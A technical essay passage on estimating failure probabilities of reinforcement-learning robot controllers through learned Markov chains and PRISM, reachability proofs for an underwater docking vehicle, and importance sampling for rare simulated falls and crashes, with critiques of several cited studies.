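pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / (total number of moves from i).

A smaller example with invented counts shows the rest of the calculation. Suppose 300 missions all start far from obstacles, and there are only two bands.

| Current state | Next: far | Next: near | Next: finished | Next: crashed |
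|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 8,800 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Near | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Let x be the probability that a robot in the far band eventually crashes, and y the same probability for a robot in the near band. Dividing each count by its row total gives

x = 0.88x + 0.10y
y = 0.45x + 0.50y + 0.05

The solution is y = 0.4 and x = 1/3, so a third of missions end in a crash. PRISM does the same calculation for much larger chains. The query for this probability would be P=? [ F "crashed" ], where F means "eventually".

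### The TurtleBot under sensor noise

Dong and colleagues define safety as the probability that a mission ends without a crash. They used PRISM to calculate it and several other properties. Robustness is the share of missions entering the most dangerous band that still end safely. Resilience depends on how close a robot is to obstacles, and for how long, in missions without a crash. Detection measures how soon the robot first enters the most dangerous band. They also defined recovery, the time a robot takes to return to negligible risk, but PRISM could not calculate it.

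Dong and colleagues added random errors to the sensor readings and raised their spread in steps from 0.1 to 2.0. As the noise increased, safety and robustness fell roughly in line with the share of successful missions, while the scores for detection and resilience rose. A higher detection score means only that the robot got into danger sooner, so it seems odd to count it as an improvement. The rise in resilience may also be misleading. Dong and colleagues suggest that many of the worst missions now ended in crashes, which the definition of resilience leaves out.

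The precision of these results is hard to judge because the team calculated no confidence intervals. They used 300 missions at each setting because the curves had levelled off by then. But a running average levels off whether or not it is accurate, since after 300 missions one more can change the percentage by at most a third of a point. For a probability near one half, 300 missions leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

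The noise may also have affected the chain. Dong and colleagues say the sensor readings can be used to determine which band the robot is in. If they used the noisy readings for this, a robot standing still could appear to move between bands, and the chain would reflect the sensor's errors as well as the robot's movements.

A mission in this study can count as safe even if the robot never reaches its goal. Early in training, the robot moved too cautiously to reach the goal, and its safety score was high. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a policy of driving in circles is safe but unacceptable. The York team avoids this problem with a separate requirement for reaching the goal.

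### The formulas for the delivery vehicle

The York verification team also built a Markov chain. Each state records the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The status, m, is 0 while the vehicle is travelling outside the zones, 1 inside a zone, 2 after a collision and 3 at the goal. The published properties for success and collision are

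C1: P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6
C2: P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

Read literally, these formulas are satisfied by a vehicle that crashes in at least 60 percent of missions and reaches the goal in at most 10 percent. The reported results of 60.4 percent success and 5.8 percent collisions make sense only if the two labels are swapped, so the mistake is probably in the paper rather than in the calculation. The formulas also lack the operator for "eventually". In the form given in PRISM's manual, the success requirement would be P>=0.6 [ F m=3 ].

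A third property, R0, is the expected time in unsafe zones before m = 2. PRISM returns infinity for this type of property unless the system reaches the target with probability 1. The vehicle is not certain to reach the goal or certain to reach the obstacle, so R0 would be infinite whichever of the two m = 2 denotes, yet the reported value is 17.52 steps. The team presumably ran a different query, such as one that counts until the mission ends for any reason. Even the right query would return an average, which would not show whether the limit of 20 steps is met.

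Mistakes like these are easy to make when people translate requirements by hand. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to turn structured requirements into formal properties automatically, then feeds the verification results back into the assurance case. A template could easily prevent a missing operator, but it might not prevent exchanged labels if the person filling it in confuses the two states.

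### What the chain adds to direct counting

In the invented example, the chain gave a crash probability of one third, which matches the table's 100 crashes in 300 missions. The two always agree if every recorded mission runs to its end, the chain starts missions in the observed proportions, and each probability is a simple share of the counts. The chain then reproduces the average number of visits to every state, including the final ones, however crudely the analyst has sorted the states.

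If the York team built its chain this way, the 60.4 percent is just the 3,020 successes in its 5,000 trials, and a bad model of the vehicle would have given the same figure. The agreement that Imrie and colleagues report between the test results and the model-checking results is therefore not evidence that the chain is a good model. It only shows that another 5,000 trials gave a similar result, which the team could have found by counting successes.

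The TurtleBot chain does not satisfy the conditions, because it ends missions with the same probability at every step, chosen to match the average mission length. Suppose a robot has a 0.5 percent chance of crashing on each step and otherwise drives for exactly 100 steps. It crashes in 39 percent of missions. A chain that ends missions with a probability of 1 in 100 per step would give only 33 percent, because many of its missions end early, before the robot has had time to crash.

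A chain is more useful for estimating the effects of untested changes, which counting old missions cannot do. Suppose a better sensor halved the probability of crashing from the near band, from 0.05 to 0.025 per step, and the robot returned to the far band instead of crashing. Solving the equations again gives a crash probability of 20 percent. This is more than half of the original 33 percent because a robot that escapes once can come back and crash later. Dong and colleagues also point out that analysts can add other evidence to a chain, such as component failure rates from a conventional hazard analysis.

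When direct sampling can answer a question, the evidence favours using it over a learned model. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared chains learned from recorded runs with direct simulation, giving both the same computing time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Direct simulation was significantly more accurate. The learned chains were accurate when the real system had few states, such as eight, but could be very inaccurate for larger systems. Neither method worked for very rare events. A chain learned from runs without a failure gives failure a probability of zero.

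Wang and colleagues still see a use for chains when engineers cannot restart a system to collect many runs. They learned chains from one long recording of a water purification plant, and the chains predicted three sensors' readings well on another day. Engineers can also use a chain to answer questions with no time limit, which is difficult with runs of finite length. Neither advantage matters much for the simulated delivery vehicle, because the team can restart it as often as needed and its missions last at most 250 steps.

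### When merging states goes wrong

Two situations can safely share a state if their possible futures have the same probabilities. The TurtleBot chain puts a robot 1.5 metres from a wall in the same band whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it, even though the two cases have different futures. The York chain leaves out the distance to the goal, so a vehicle about to arrive can share a state with one that is still far away.

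These mergers need not change the overall crash probability, as shown above, but they can badly distort other estimates. Suppose that every mission enters an unsafe zone once, and that half of them stay for one step and the other half for 31. The average is 16 steps. A chain with a single state for the zone gives the vehicle a 1 in 16 chance of leaving at each step. This reproduces the average, but it predicts that (15/16)²⁰, or 28 percent, of missions spend more than 20 steps in the zone, when the true share is 50 percent. The prediction is wrong because the chain does not track how long the vehicle has been in the zone, so it cannot distinguish long stays from short ones.

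Wang and colleagues found a similar distortion in a protocol that computers use to elect a leader. The true probability of electing a leader within a given number of rounds jumps as the number of rounds rises, but the learned chain produced a smooth curve that was significantly wrong for three, four and five rounds.

Adding information to the states reduces the problem. For example, with a counter for steps already spent in unsafe zones, the York team could use PRISM to compute the probability of exceeding 20 directly. But each addition spreads the data over more states. With 250 energy levels and ten bands for each of the two distances, the York chain would already have 25,000 combinations. Its 5,000 trials would supply roughly 700,000 steps, fewer than 30 per combination on average, and many combinations would have none. An analyst can test whether the states are detailed enough by using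 the chain to predict something it is not guaranteed by construction to get right, such as the share of missions that spend more than 20 steps in the zones, and comparing the prediction with a count from fresh trials.

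## An underwater vehicle: combining local proofs into a failure probability

Each simulated mission of the delivery vehicle tested a single starting position, but a vehicle that is safe from one position might still crash from another a few centimetres away. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tries to cover the positions in between by using mathematical proof to check all the starting states in a small region at once. It then combines the results for many regions into a failure probability.

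The vehicle is a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot. A neural network trained by deep RL steers it into a docking cage, which the robot locates with a camera that reads a QR code. A collision with the cage counts as a failure.

### Enclosing every possible path

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. The analyst begins with a box of states, such as all positions within 10 centimetres of some point and a range of speeds. A program bounds the commands the policy could give anywhere in the box, uses the equations of motion to bound where those commands could take the vehicle, and repeats both steps from each new set. If none of the sets touches the cage, no path from the starting box can hit it. Backward reachability starts from the collision and computes the states that could lead to it.

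Computing the exact set is generally intractable when a neural network controls a nonlinear system. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, programs compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. This can cause false alarms, because the larger set may touch the cage when no real path does.

The main difficulty is stopping the enclosure from growing at every step. Suppose a vehicle is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from its target and the policy always halves the distance. The range of possible distances should shrink from 20 centimetres to 10. But a program that stores only ranges subtracts a move of 0.45 to 0.55 metres from a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 metres, and gets 0.35 to 0.65. Its lower limit assumes that a vehicle 0.9 metres away moves 0.55 metres, which the policy would do only from 1.1 metres away. The range is now 30 centimetres wide and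 grows by half at each further step. After ten steps it would be more than 11 metres wide, although the true range would be a fifth of a millimetre. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, attribute the large errors of early tools mainly to this failure to track how the controller and the vehicle depend on each other.

### Taylor models and POLAR

A Taylor model avoids much of this growth by storing a polynomial in the starting state, together with an interval that contains the polynomial's error. In the example, the program would write the starting distance as x and the move as 0.5x. The new distance is then x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which gives the correct range.

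Dong and colleagues started from POLAR (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a tool that passes Taylor models through a network one layer at a time. Each neuron first adds up its weighted inputs, which is easy because the sum of two polynomials is a polynomial. For example, adding 1 − 0.5x² with an error of ±0.1 to x + 0.1x⁴ with an error of ±0.2 gives 1 + x − 0.5x² + 0.1x⁴ with an error of ±0.3. Multiplying polynomials produces higher powers, so POLAR drops the highest terms and adds a bound on their size to the error.

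The neuron then applies an activation function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its graph has a corner at zero that a polynomial can't follow exactly. Dong and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases:

- if every possible input is negative, the output is exactly zero,
- if every possible input is positive, the Taylor model passes through unchanged,
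- if the inputs could be either, the program fits a polynomial and enlarges the error interval to cover the misfit.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the simplest fit is the straight line 0.5x + 0.25, with an error of ±0.25. A quadratic halves the error but takes more computation.

After the last layer, the program has a Taylor model of the policy's command. The equations of motion turn this into a Taylor model of the vehicle's next state, and the cycle repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that the enclosure contains every state the modelled system can reach. In their hardest test, a quadcopter with 12 state variables, POLAR computed 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds, while a competing tool took more than five hours to compute the first three. With a starting box one-eighth as wide, POLAR's calculation took 270 seconds, and the error in the variable they measured was about 600 times narrower.

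According to Dong and colleagues, the original POLAR fitted polynomials even for neurons in the first two cases. Skipping this step cut the average computing time on their network from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds. *POLAR-Express* uses the same three cases and reports a smaller saving on one benchmark, from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds, so the saving probably depends on the network and the software.

### Adding up the regions

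To get a failure probability, Dong and colleagues divide the starting states into regions C₁, C₂ and so on, and estimate the operational profile, which here gives the probability of starting in each region. Then

P(failure) = Σ G(Cᵢ) · (1 − sᵢ),

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a mission starts in region i, and sᵢ is the probability that a mission from there is safe. The verification program answers yes or no, so sᵢ is 1 if the enclosure misses the cage and 0 if it touches. The sum is therefore the total probability of the regions that the program could not prove safe.

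Here is an example with three regions and invented numbers.

| Starting region | Share of missions | Does the enclosure touch the cage? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the cage | 70% | No | 0% |
| Off to one side | 22% | No | 0% |
| Close to the frame | 8% | Yes | 8% |

The estimated failure probability is 8 percent, but the true figure could be much lower. If only a quarter of the missions from the third region ended in a collision, the vehicle would fail in 2 percent of all missions. The analyst can often reduce the estimate by splitting the region. If one part accounts for 5 percent of all missions and the program proves it safe, the estimate falls to 3 percent.

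However, small regions require many runs of the verifier. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes this trade-off and reports that large regions often remain undecided. If six numbers describe the starting state, halving the width of every region in every dimension multiplies the number of regions by 64.

### The docking experiments

Dong and colleagues could not cover every possible starting state, so they used a sample of 500 from a real water tank. They compared their method with point sampling, which follows a single path from each chosen point. Their method gave a lower estimate of safety, as expected, because it counts a whole box as unsafe if it finds one possible collision. The difference may include both real collisions that point sampling missed and false alarms, but the comparison does not separate them. The team left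 the original POLAR out of this comparison because it made almost every box appear unsafe.

The vehicle's estimated safety was fairly low. Dong and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded quick docking but not safety, so the vehicle tended to head straight for the cage.

According to the paper's 2022 preprint, the original POLAR's bounds became too loose after 50 steps, so the team reset the input range at every step when comparing it with the improved version. The comparison therefore shows only that the new bounds are tighter for single steps, not for a whole docking run. It's unclear whether the team also reset the range in the safety proofs. If so, each proof would cover only the next move from a freshly measured state. But the published paper describes errors accumulating during a docking run, which suggests that at least some proofs cover several steps.

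The other detail is a dead zone of ±0.1 around the target values, which helped the vehicle settle and kept the enclosures from growing. A proof that relies on the dead zone applies only to vehicles with one.

In the physical tests, the team started the real vehicle only from states verified as safe, to avoid crashing into the cage. The paper illustrates one such run, in which the reachable region stayed clear of the cage. A collision would have exposed a mistake in the model, so the tests were a worthwhile check, but they cannot show how many of the unproved starts are safe. In one unproved case, the enclosure spread quickly until it allowed for a collision with the cage, even though the vehicle was not at the enclosure's edge.

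### Which assumptions make the figure cautious

The estimate is conservative because the enclosure's extra room can make a safe region look unsafe but never the reverse. The allowance for sensor error is also conservative, as long as real errors stay within the assumed range.

Using one representative point per region can make the estimated failure probability too low. The formula applies the result at the centre of a region to the whole region, which is valid if the verified box fills the region. But if the region is a cube 1 metre wide and the box is 20 centimetres wide, the proof covers less than 1 percent of the volume, and the analyst should count the rest as unsafe. Unchecked regions add nothing to the sum, as if they were safe, unless the analyst divides by the total probability of the sampled regions.

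The analyst also risks using the operational profile twice. If starting states are drawn at random from the profile, common regions already appear more often, and weighting them again distorts the result. Suppose 90 percent of missions start in a safe region and 10 percent in one where every mission fails. The correct failure probability is 10 percent, but double weighting gives 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2 percent. With random starts, the analyst should calculate the share of starts that the program could not prove safe, without further weighting. Dong and colleagues obtained their profile from random starts in the tank, and the paper does not make clear whether they then weighted the same states again.

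A simple count also allows a confidence bound, which the docking formula lacks. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, derive one for controllers that steer by camera. They draw N starting states at random and verify each against every image that a model of the camera's view could produce. If V of the states pass, then

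P(safe) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

with confidence 1 − δ. For 500 starts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so even a perfect result would guarantee only 93.9 percent safety. The zero-failure bound gives 99.4 percent for the same result.

Proof therefore does not reduce the number of random starts needed. To show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, the program would still have to prove all of about 30,000 starts safe, which would take 56 hours on one processor core at 6.7 seconds each. The advantage of proof over ordinary testing is that it covers every sensor error in the assumed range for each start, rather than one error chosen at random.

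The estimated profile can make the result too high or too low. Dong and colleagues checked that their profile changed less and less as they added 50 starts at a time. This shows that more starts in the tank would make little difference, but starts at sea could be very different. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model for small samples, which gives each share a range instead of a single value. If m of M recorded missions started in a region, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where the analyst chooses a larger s to allow for more missing data. With 25 missions, none of them starting close to the frame, and s = 2, that region could still account for up to 7.4 percent of missions.

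The assumption of known dynamics is probably the most dangerous, because one mistake in the equations can invalidate every proof. In the three-region example, suppose the equations leave out a current that causes a collision in 1 in 10 missions that start in front of the cage. The true failure probability then rises by 7 percentage points, from 2 to 9 percent, which is higher than the 8 percent estimate that was meant to be cautious.

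Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a complete physical model could limit their method. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) needs no equations. It runs the policy as a black box, adds random noise to its sensors and motors, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the failures. This works with any simulator, but random noise may never produce the most dangerous combination of errors, and the gap between simulation and reality remains.

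### From a system target to a component target

Whether a failure probability of 8 percent is acceptable depends on the rest of the vehicle. Dong, Huang and colleagues explain how to derive a target for a learned component from a target for the whole system in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Their main case study also uses a BlueROV2, this time in simulation. A neural network identifies objects such as pipes, gas tanks and the docking cage, and a conventional controller steers the vehicle.

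The analysts begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they ask what would happen if the data passing between two parts of the vehicle were late, missing or wrong. For example, a wrong label for an object could lead to erratic navigation and then a collision. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that connects such causes to an accident through AND and OR gates. If they know the probability of each cause, they can calculate the probability of the accident. They can also start from a tolerable accident rate and work backwards to a limit on how often each component may fail.

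Suppose, for example, that the docking vehicle's owner accepts one collision per 1,000 missions and that thruster faults alone cause 0.2 (these numbers are again invented). Bad steering can then cause at most 0.8. If a separate acoustic guidance system prevents nine out of ten collisions that bad steering would otherwise cause, the steering policy may fail in 8 missions per 1,000, or 0.8 percent. A policy with an estimated failure probability of 8 percent is ten times too high. The calculation assumes that the acoustic system works just as well in conditions where the policy fails.

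The target for the whole system has to come from another source. Under the framework, it could be based on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, although a lack of data could make this difficult.

### What changes for a controller

The Liverpool framework uses much the same weighted sum to check the classifier against its target. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the network misclassifies inputs from each cell, and weights the results by the operational profile. It also calculates an upper confidence bound by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimate. In an example with 62,500 cells, the estimated error rate is 0.489 percent and the 97.5 percent upper bound is 0.490 percent. This bound looks too low because it equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. Using the standard deviation, as the formula requires,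 would give 0.88 percent. The published bound is right only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

Failures are easier to recognise with a controller than with a classifier. For a cell without labelled data, the classifier framework takes a majority vote of the network's own answers as the truth, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as perfect. A collision needs no label, because the program only has to check whether the enclosure overlaps the cage. The operational profile is also simpler for a controller, because a few positions and speeds can describe a starting state. Each image in the BlueROV2 classifier study contains 196,608 values, which the team compressed to eight before estimating the profile.

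The proof is harder for a docking policy. The framework treats a classifier's inputs as independent, but the policy works in a closed loop, so the analyst has to assess whole missions from random starting states. At every step, the program has to pass its enclosure through the network and then through the equations of motion, so errors can build up.

The two results also belong at different levels of the fault tree. A misclassification is several events away from a collision, and the analyst needs the rest of the tree to connect them. The docking sum already estimates the probability of a collision, because the enclosure includes the vehicle's movement, but the analyst still has to add thruster faults and any other causes that the equations leave out.

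## Simulated walking and driving: estimating rare failures

When a policy rarely fails, estimating its failure rate by testing from random starts takes a very large number of runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes a method that needs fewer. The researchers trained a neural network to predict which starts are likely to lead to failure, tested those starts more often than random sampling would, and reweighted the results to remove the resulting bias.

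The experiments tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid starts in a random pose and has to stay standing, and an episode counts as a failure if the humanoid's head drops below a set height. In the other, a car drives alone around a random track in the racing simulator TORCS, and any collision with a wall is a failure.

Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes. Five separately trained policies fell at a median rate of about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 10,000 random test episodes would contain no falls 91 percent of the time, and even 300,000 would contain none about 7 percent of the time. Measuring the rate to within about 10 percent would require roughly 100 falls, or 11 million episodes. At the speed of these simulations, that would take about 320 days of processor time.

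### How importance sampling works

The failure probability is again a sum weighted by the operational profile P(x), where x is now a starting condition and f(x) the chance that an episode starting from x fails:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x).

Importance sampling draws the starts from a different distribution Q, the proposal distribution, which favours dangerous starts. Each result then gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so a start that the tester draws ten times too often counts for a tenth. If cᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimate from n tests is

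p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ.

The expected value of each term is

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = Σ P(x) · f(x) = p.

The estimate is unbiased for any proposal Q that gives nonzero probability to every start from which the policy can fail, because Q cancels in the expectation. The choice of Q affects only how much the estimate varies from run to run.

That variation is smallest when the mean square of a term, Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x), is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))², with equality when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The tester should therefore weight P(x) for each start x by the square root of its failure probability, f(x).

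Favouring starts in proportion to f(x) itself is no better than plain random testing if every start has some chance of failure, because the mean square is p in both cases. Nearly all the tests go to the worst starts, and the few failures elsewhere get very large weights.

Here is an example with invented failure rates.

| Starting pose | Share in use | Chance of a fall | Share in tests | Weight |
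|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.7% | 1.99 |
| Awkward | 1% | 1 in 100 | 50.3% | 0.02 |

The true failure probability is 1.01 in 10,000. Of 10,000 tests, about 5,000 start from an awkward pose, and about 50 of those end in a fall. Each of these falls counts as 0.02, so the total is about 1 and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 20 percent. Plain random testing would need about 26 times as many tests for the same precision.

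A single fall from a steady pose would triple the estimate, but only about 1 in 200 such runs would contain one. Missing these falls hardly matters here, because steady poses cause only 1 percent of all falls, but it would matter a great deal if the tester had mistaken dangerous poses for steady ones.

### Learning from weaker agents

The tester does not know f(x) and cannot learn it from the finished policy, which fails too rarely. Earlier versions of the policy failed much more often, especially when the training program added random noise to their actions to make them explore. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the last 200,000 training episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. Their network learned to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise.

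The predictor can be wrong about the overall level of risk. If an early version falls 100 times as often as the final one, but from the same poses in the same proportions, its record gives the same proposal distribution because the factor of 100 cancels. The early record also contains 100 times as many falls to learn from.

To draw a start from the proposal, the tester draws one from the operational profile and keeps it with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. The tester simulates only the starts that are kept, which saves time because predicting a start's risk is much faster than simulating an episode.

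### Finding a failure and estimating the rate

The predictor can also speed up the search for a single failure. For the humanoid, the search program draws 10,000 random poses, simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the humanoid falls. For the car, it draws 1,000 tracks each time. The table gives the median number of simulated episodes before the first failure, across five policies for each task.

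| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 65 to 250 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 2,100 to 3,800 |

For the humanoid, finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the process was 61 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This typically found a humanoid fall within about 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five policies, probably because that policy had learned to handle those starting conditions without becoming safe in general.

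The savings were smaller for estimating the failure probability. The team first measured the true failure rates with 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. They then counted how many episodes each method needed for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many.

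A factor of three is a wide margin. If the true rate is 1 in 110,000, any estimate between 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 37,000 counts as accurate. A method that never sampled a failure type responsible for 60 percent of all falls could still meet this standard. However, importance sampling also did better at the stricter margins the team tried. The 95 percent figure comes from comparing many repeated runs with a known answer and is not a confidence bound. An assessor of a new policy usually has only one run and no known answer.

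Estimates that take less computation also help developers choose which version of a policy to use. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those versions. Using importance sampling, the team selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor strategy, because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

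### How an estimate can miss most of the failures

The method assumes that the finished policy fails in much the same situations as earlier versions did. Suppose the humanoid learns late in training to recover from a backward lean with a quick step, but occasionally trips over its own foot. Earlier versions never took that step, so their records contain no such trips. The predictor may then rate these poses as safe, and the tester will rarely try them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones.

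Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that such an error can go undetected. In their example, failures occur at both ends of a normal distribution, but the proposal covers only one end. Similarly, suppose that random sideways pushes follow a normal distribution, and that the humanoid falls if a push exceeds 4 standard deviations to the left or 3.5 to the right. The true failure probability is 26 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about the falls to the left centres the proposal on a push of 4 standard deviations to the left. About half of 10,000 tests then end in a fall, and the estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, about one-eighth of the true probability, with a calculated standard error of 2 percent.

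This estimate is still unbiased. About one test in 31 trillion would include a strong enough push to the right, and its weight would be in the billions, so the average over all possible runs is correct. But practically every run that anyone could carry out gives a figure far too low.

The comparison with 20 million random episodes is the better evidence that Uesato and colleagues' predictor had not missed most of the failures. It is much stronger than their argument that the results demonstrate good coverage because a badly neglected failure type would make the variance of the estimates very large. The true variance would be very large, but the neglected failures don't appear in a single run, so the variance calculated from that run stays small.

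The paper also suggests running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests give some protection against failures the predictor misses, because their results don't depend on it. If 15,000 random episodes contain no failure, the zero-failure bound is 1 in 5,000, but that is still 22 times the humanoid's actual failure rate.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine the two kinds of test in one proposal. A share α of the starts comes from the regions that look dangerous and the rest from the operational profile, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This cap allows them to prove an upper bound. With confidence 1 − β,

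p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. They tested the bound on a simulated quadcopter with a conventional controller and a true failure probability of about 1.37 percent. A million weighted tests gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent, against 1.43 percent for a million plain ones. The gain was small partly because their model of the dangerous region was inaccurate, so they drew only 15 percent of the starts from it.

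For rare failures, this bound requires more tests than plain testing. With α at one half and 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is about 17/n. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take at least 172,000 tests, even if none of them failed, while plain testing needs 30,000. A better inequality could narrow the gap but not reverse it without further assumptions. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure the failures that the predictor anticipates. The tester can rely only on tests drawn from the operational profile to reveal failures that the predictor misses, and ruling those out takes as many such tests as plain testing does.

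Arief and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a larger region that encloses all the failures. Errors therefore make the estimate too high rather than too low, as with the reachable sets for the underwater vehicle. Their guarantee requires that making the conditions more severe never turns a failure into a success. A learned policy may not meet this requirement. For example, a simulated walker might stumble after a moderate push but brace itself against a strong one.

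Another option is to keep the sampling unchanged and use a classifier only to subtract some of the random variation from the test results, as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) describes. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is bad. Every failure type appears as often as it would in use, so the humanoid still falls in only one of every 110,000 episodes.

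### Steering the environment at every step

The DeepMind method varies only the starting conditions of an episode, but many failures depend on later events, such as another car accelerating at the wrong moment. Other researchers therefore train an adversary, a program that alters the probabilities of gusts, sensor errors or other drivers' actions at every step. Accelerated tests of road vehicles and adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems use similar adversaries.

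Let d(xₜ | sₜ) be the normal probability of disturbance xₜ when the system is in state sₜ, and q(xₜ | sₜ) the probability under the adversary. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

The policy and the laws of motion are the same with or without the adversary, so their probabilities cancel in the weights. But the weights can still vary by orders of magnitude. If the adversary raises the chance of a gust from 10 to 50 percent at every step, five gusts in a row have a weight of 1/3,125, and five calm steps have a weight of 19. The adversary therefore needs to intervene mainly in states where a disturbance affects the outcome.

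*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses RL to train the adversary. Let v(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in a crash. The ideal adversary multiplies the normal probability of each event by v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state the event leads to. For example, if the risk of a crash is now 1 in 1,000 and another car's acceleration would raise it to 1 in 100, the adversary makes that acceleration ten times as likely.

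With this adversary, every episode ends in a crash. The ratios cancel, so each episode's weight is exactly the crash probability at the start, and one episode would be enough. But v is what the tester is trying to find, so the program has to estimate v and improve the adversary together.

In one test, a simulated car with a simple fixed policy had a crash rate of 1.7 in a million when turning left at an intersection. The program's estimates settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a crash. But the estimates were rough, averaging 2.8 in a million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million.

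An older technique, the cross-entropy method, produced crashes even more often in that test, but its estimates of the crash rate were all close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that its adversary concentrated on a few kinds of crash. The standard deviation of the estimates was also close to zero, so close agreement between repeated runs does not prove that an estimate is accurate.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. With a single adversary, ten runs of 50,000 simulations each gave estimates that were on average 51 percent too low, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. The adversary tended to find only one direction of fall. With two adversaries, each specialised in one direction, the average error shrank to 4 percent. This solution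 is easy to apply to a pendulum but harder to apply to a humanoid, because nobody knows in advance how many ways a humanoid can fall.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer described a more accurate method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), presented at a 2025 conference. Their adversary is a neural network trained on simulated episodes that fail or nearly fail. They tested the method on a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, and two aircraft safety systems, with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations per run, the average error was between 6 and 18 percent, compared with 28 to 81 percent for random testing. Corso and colleagues' method underestimated the failure rates of both aircraft systems by 91 percent on average.

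The adversary can also help engineers understand a failure and identify what to fix. For an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground, the adversary learned to add errors to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The pendulum, the car and the F-16 all followed conventional control rules, so these results don't show how well the method would find the failures of a policy trained by RL.

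Newer methods can still overlook a type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a problem with only two variables and three failure regions, in which an adaptive method can easily miss the third region and give a biased estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to language model outputs in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, for events as rare as one in a billion. They had independent reference probabilities to check their estimates against.

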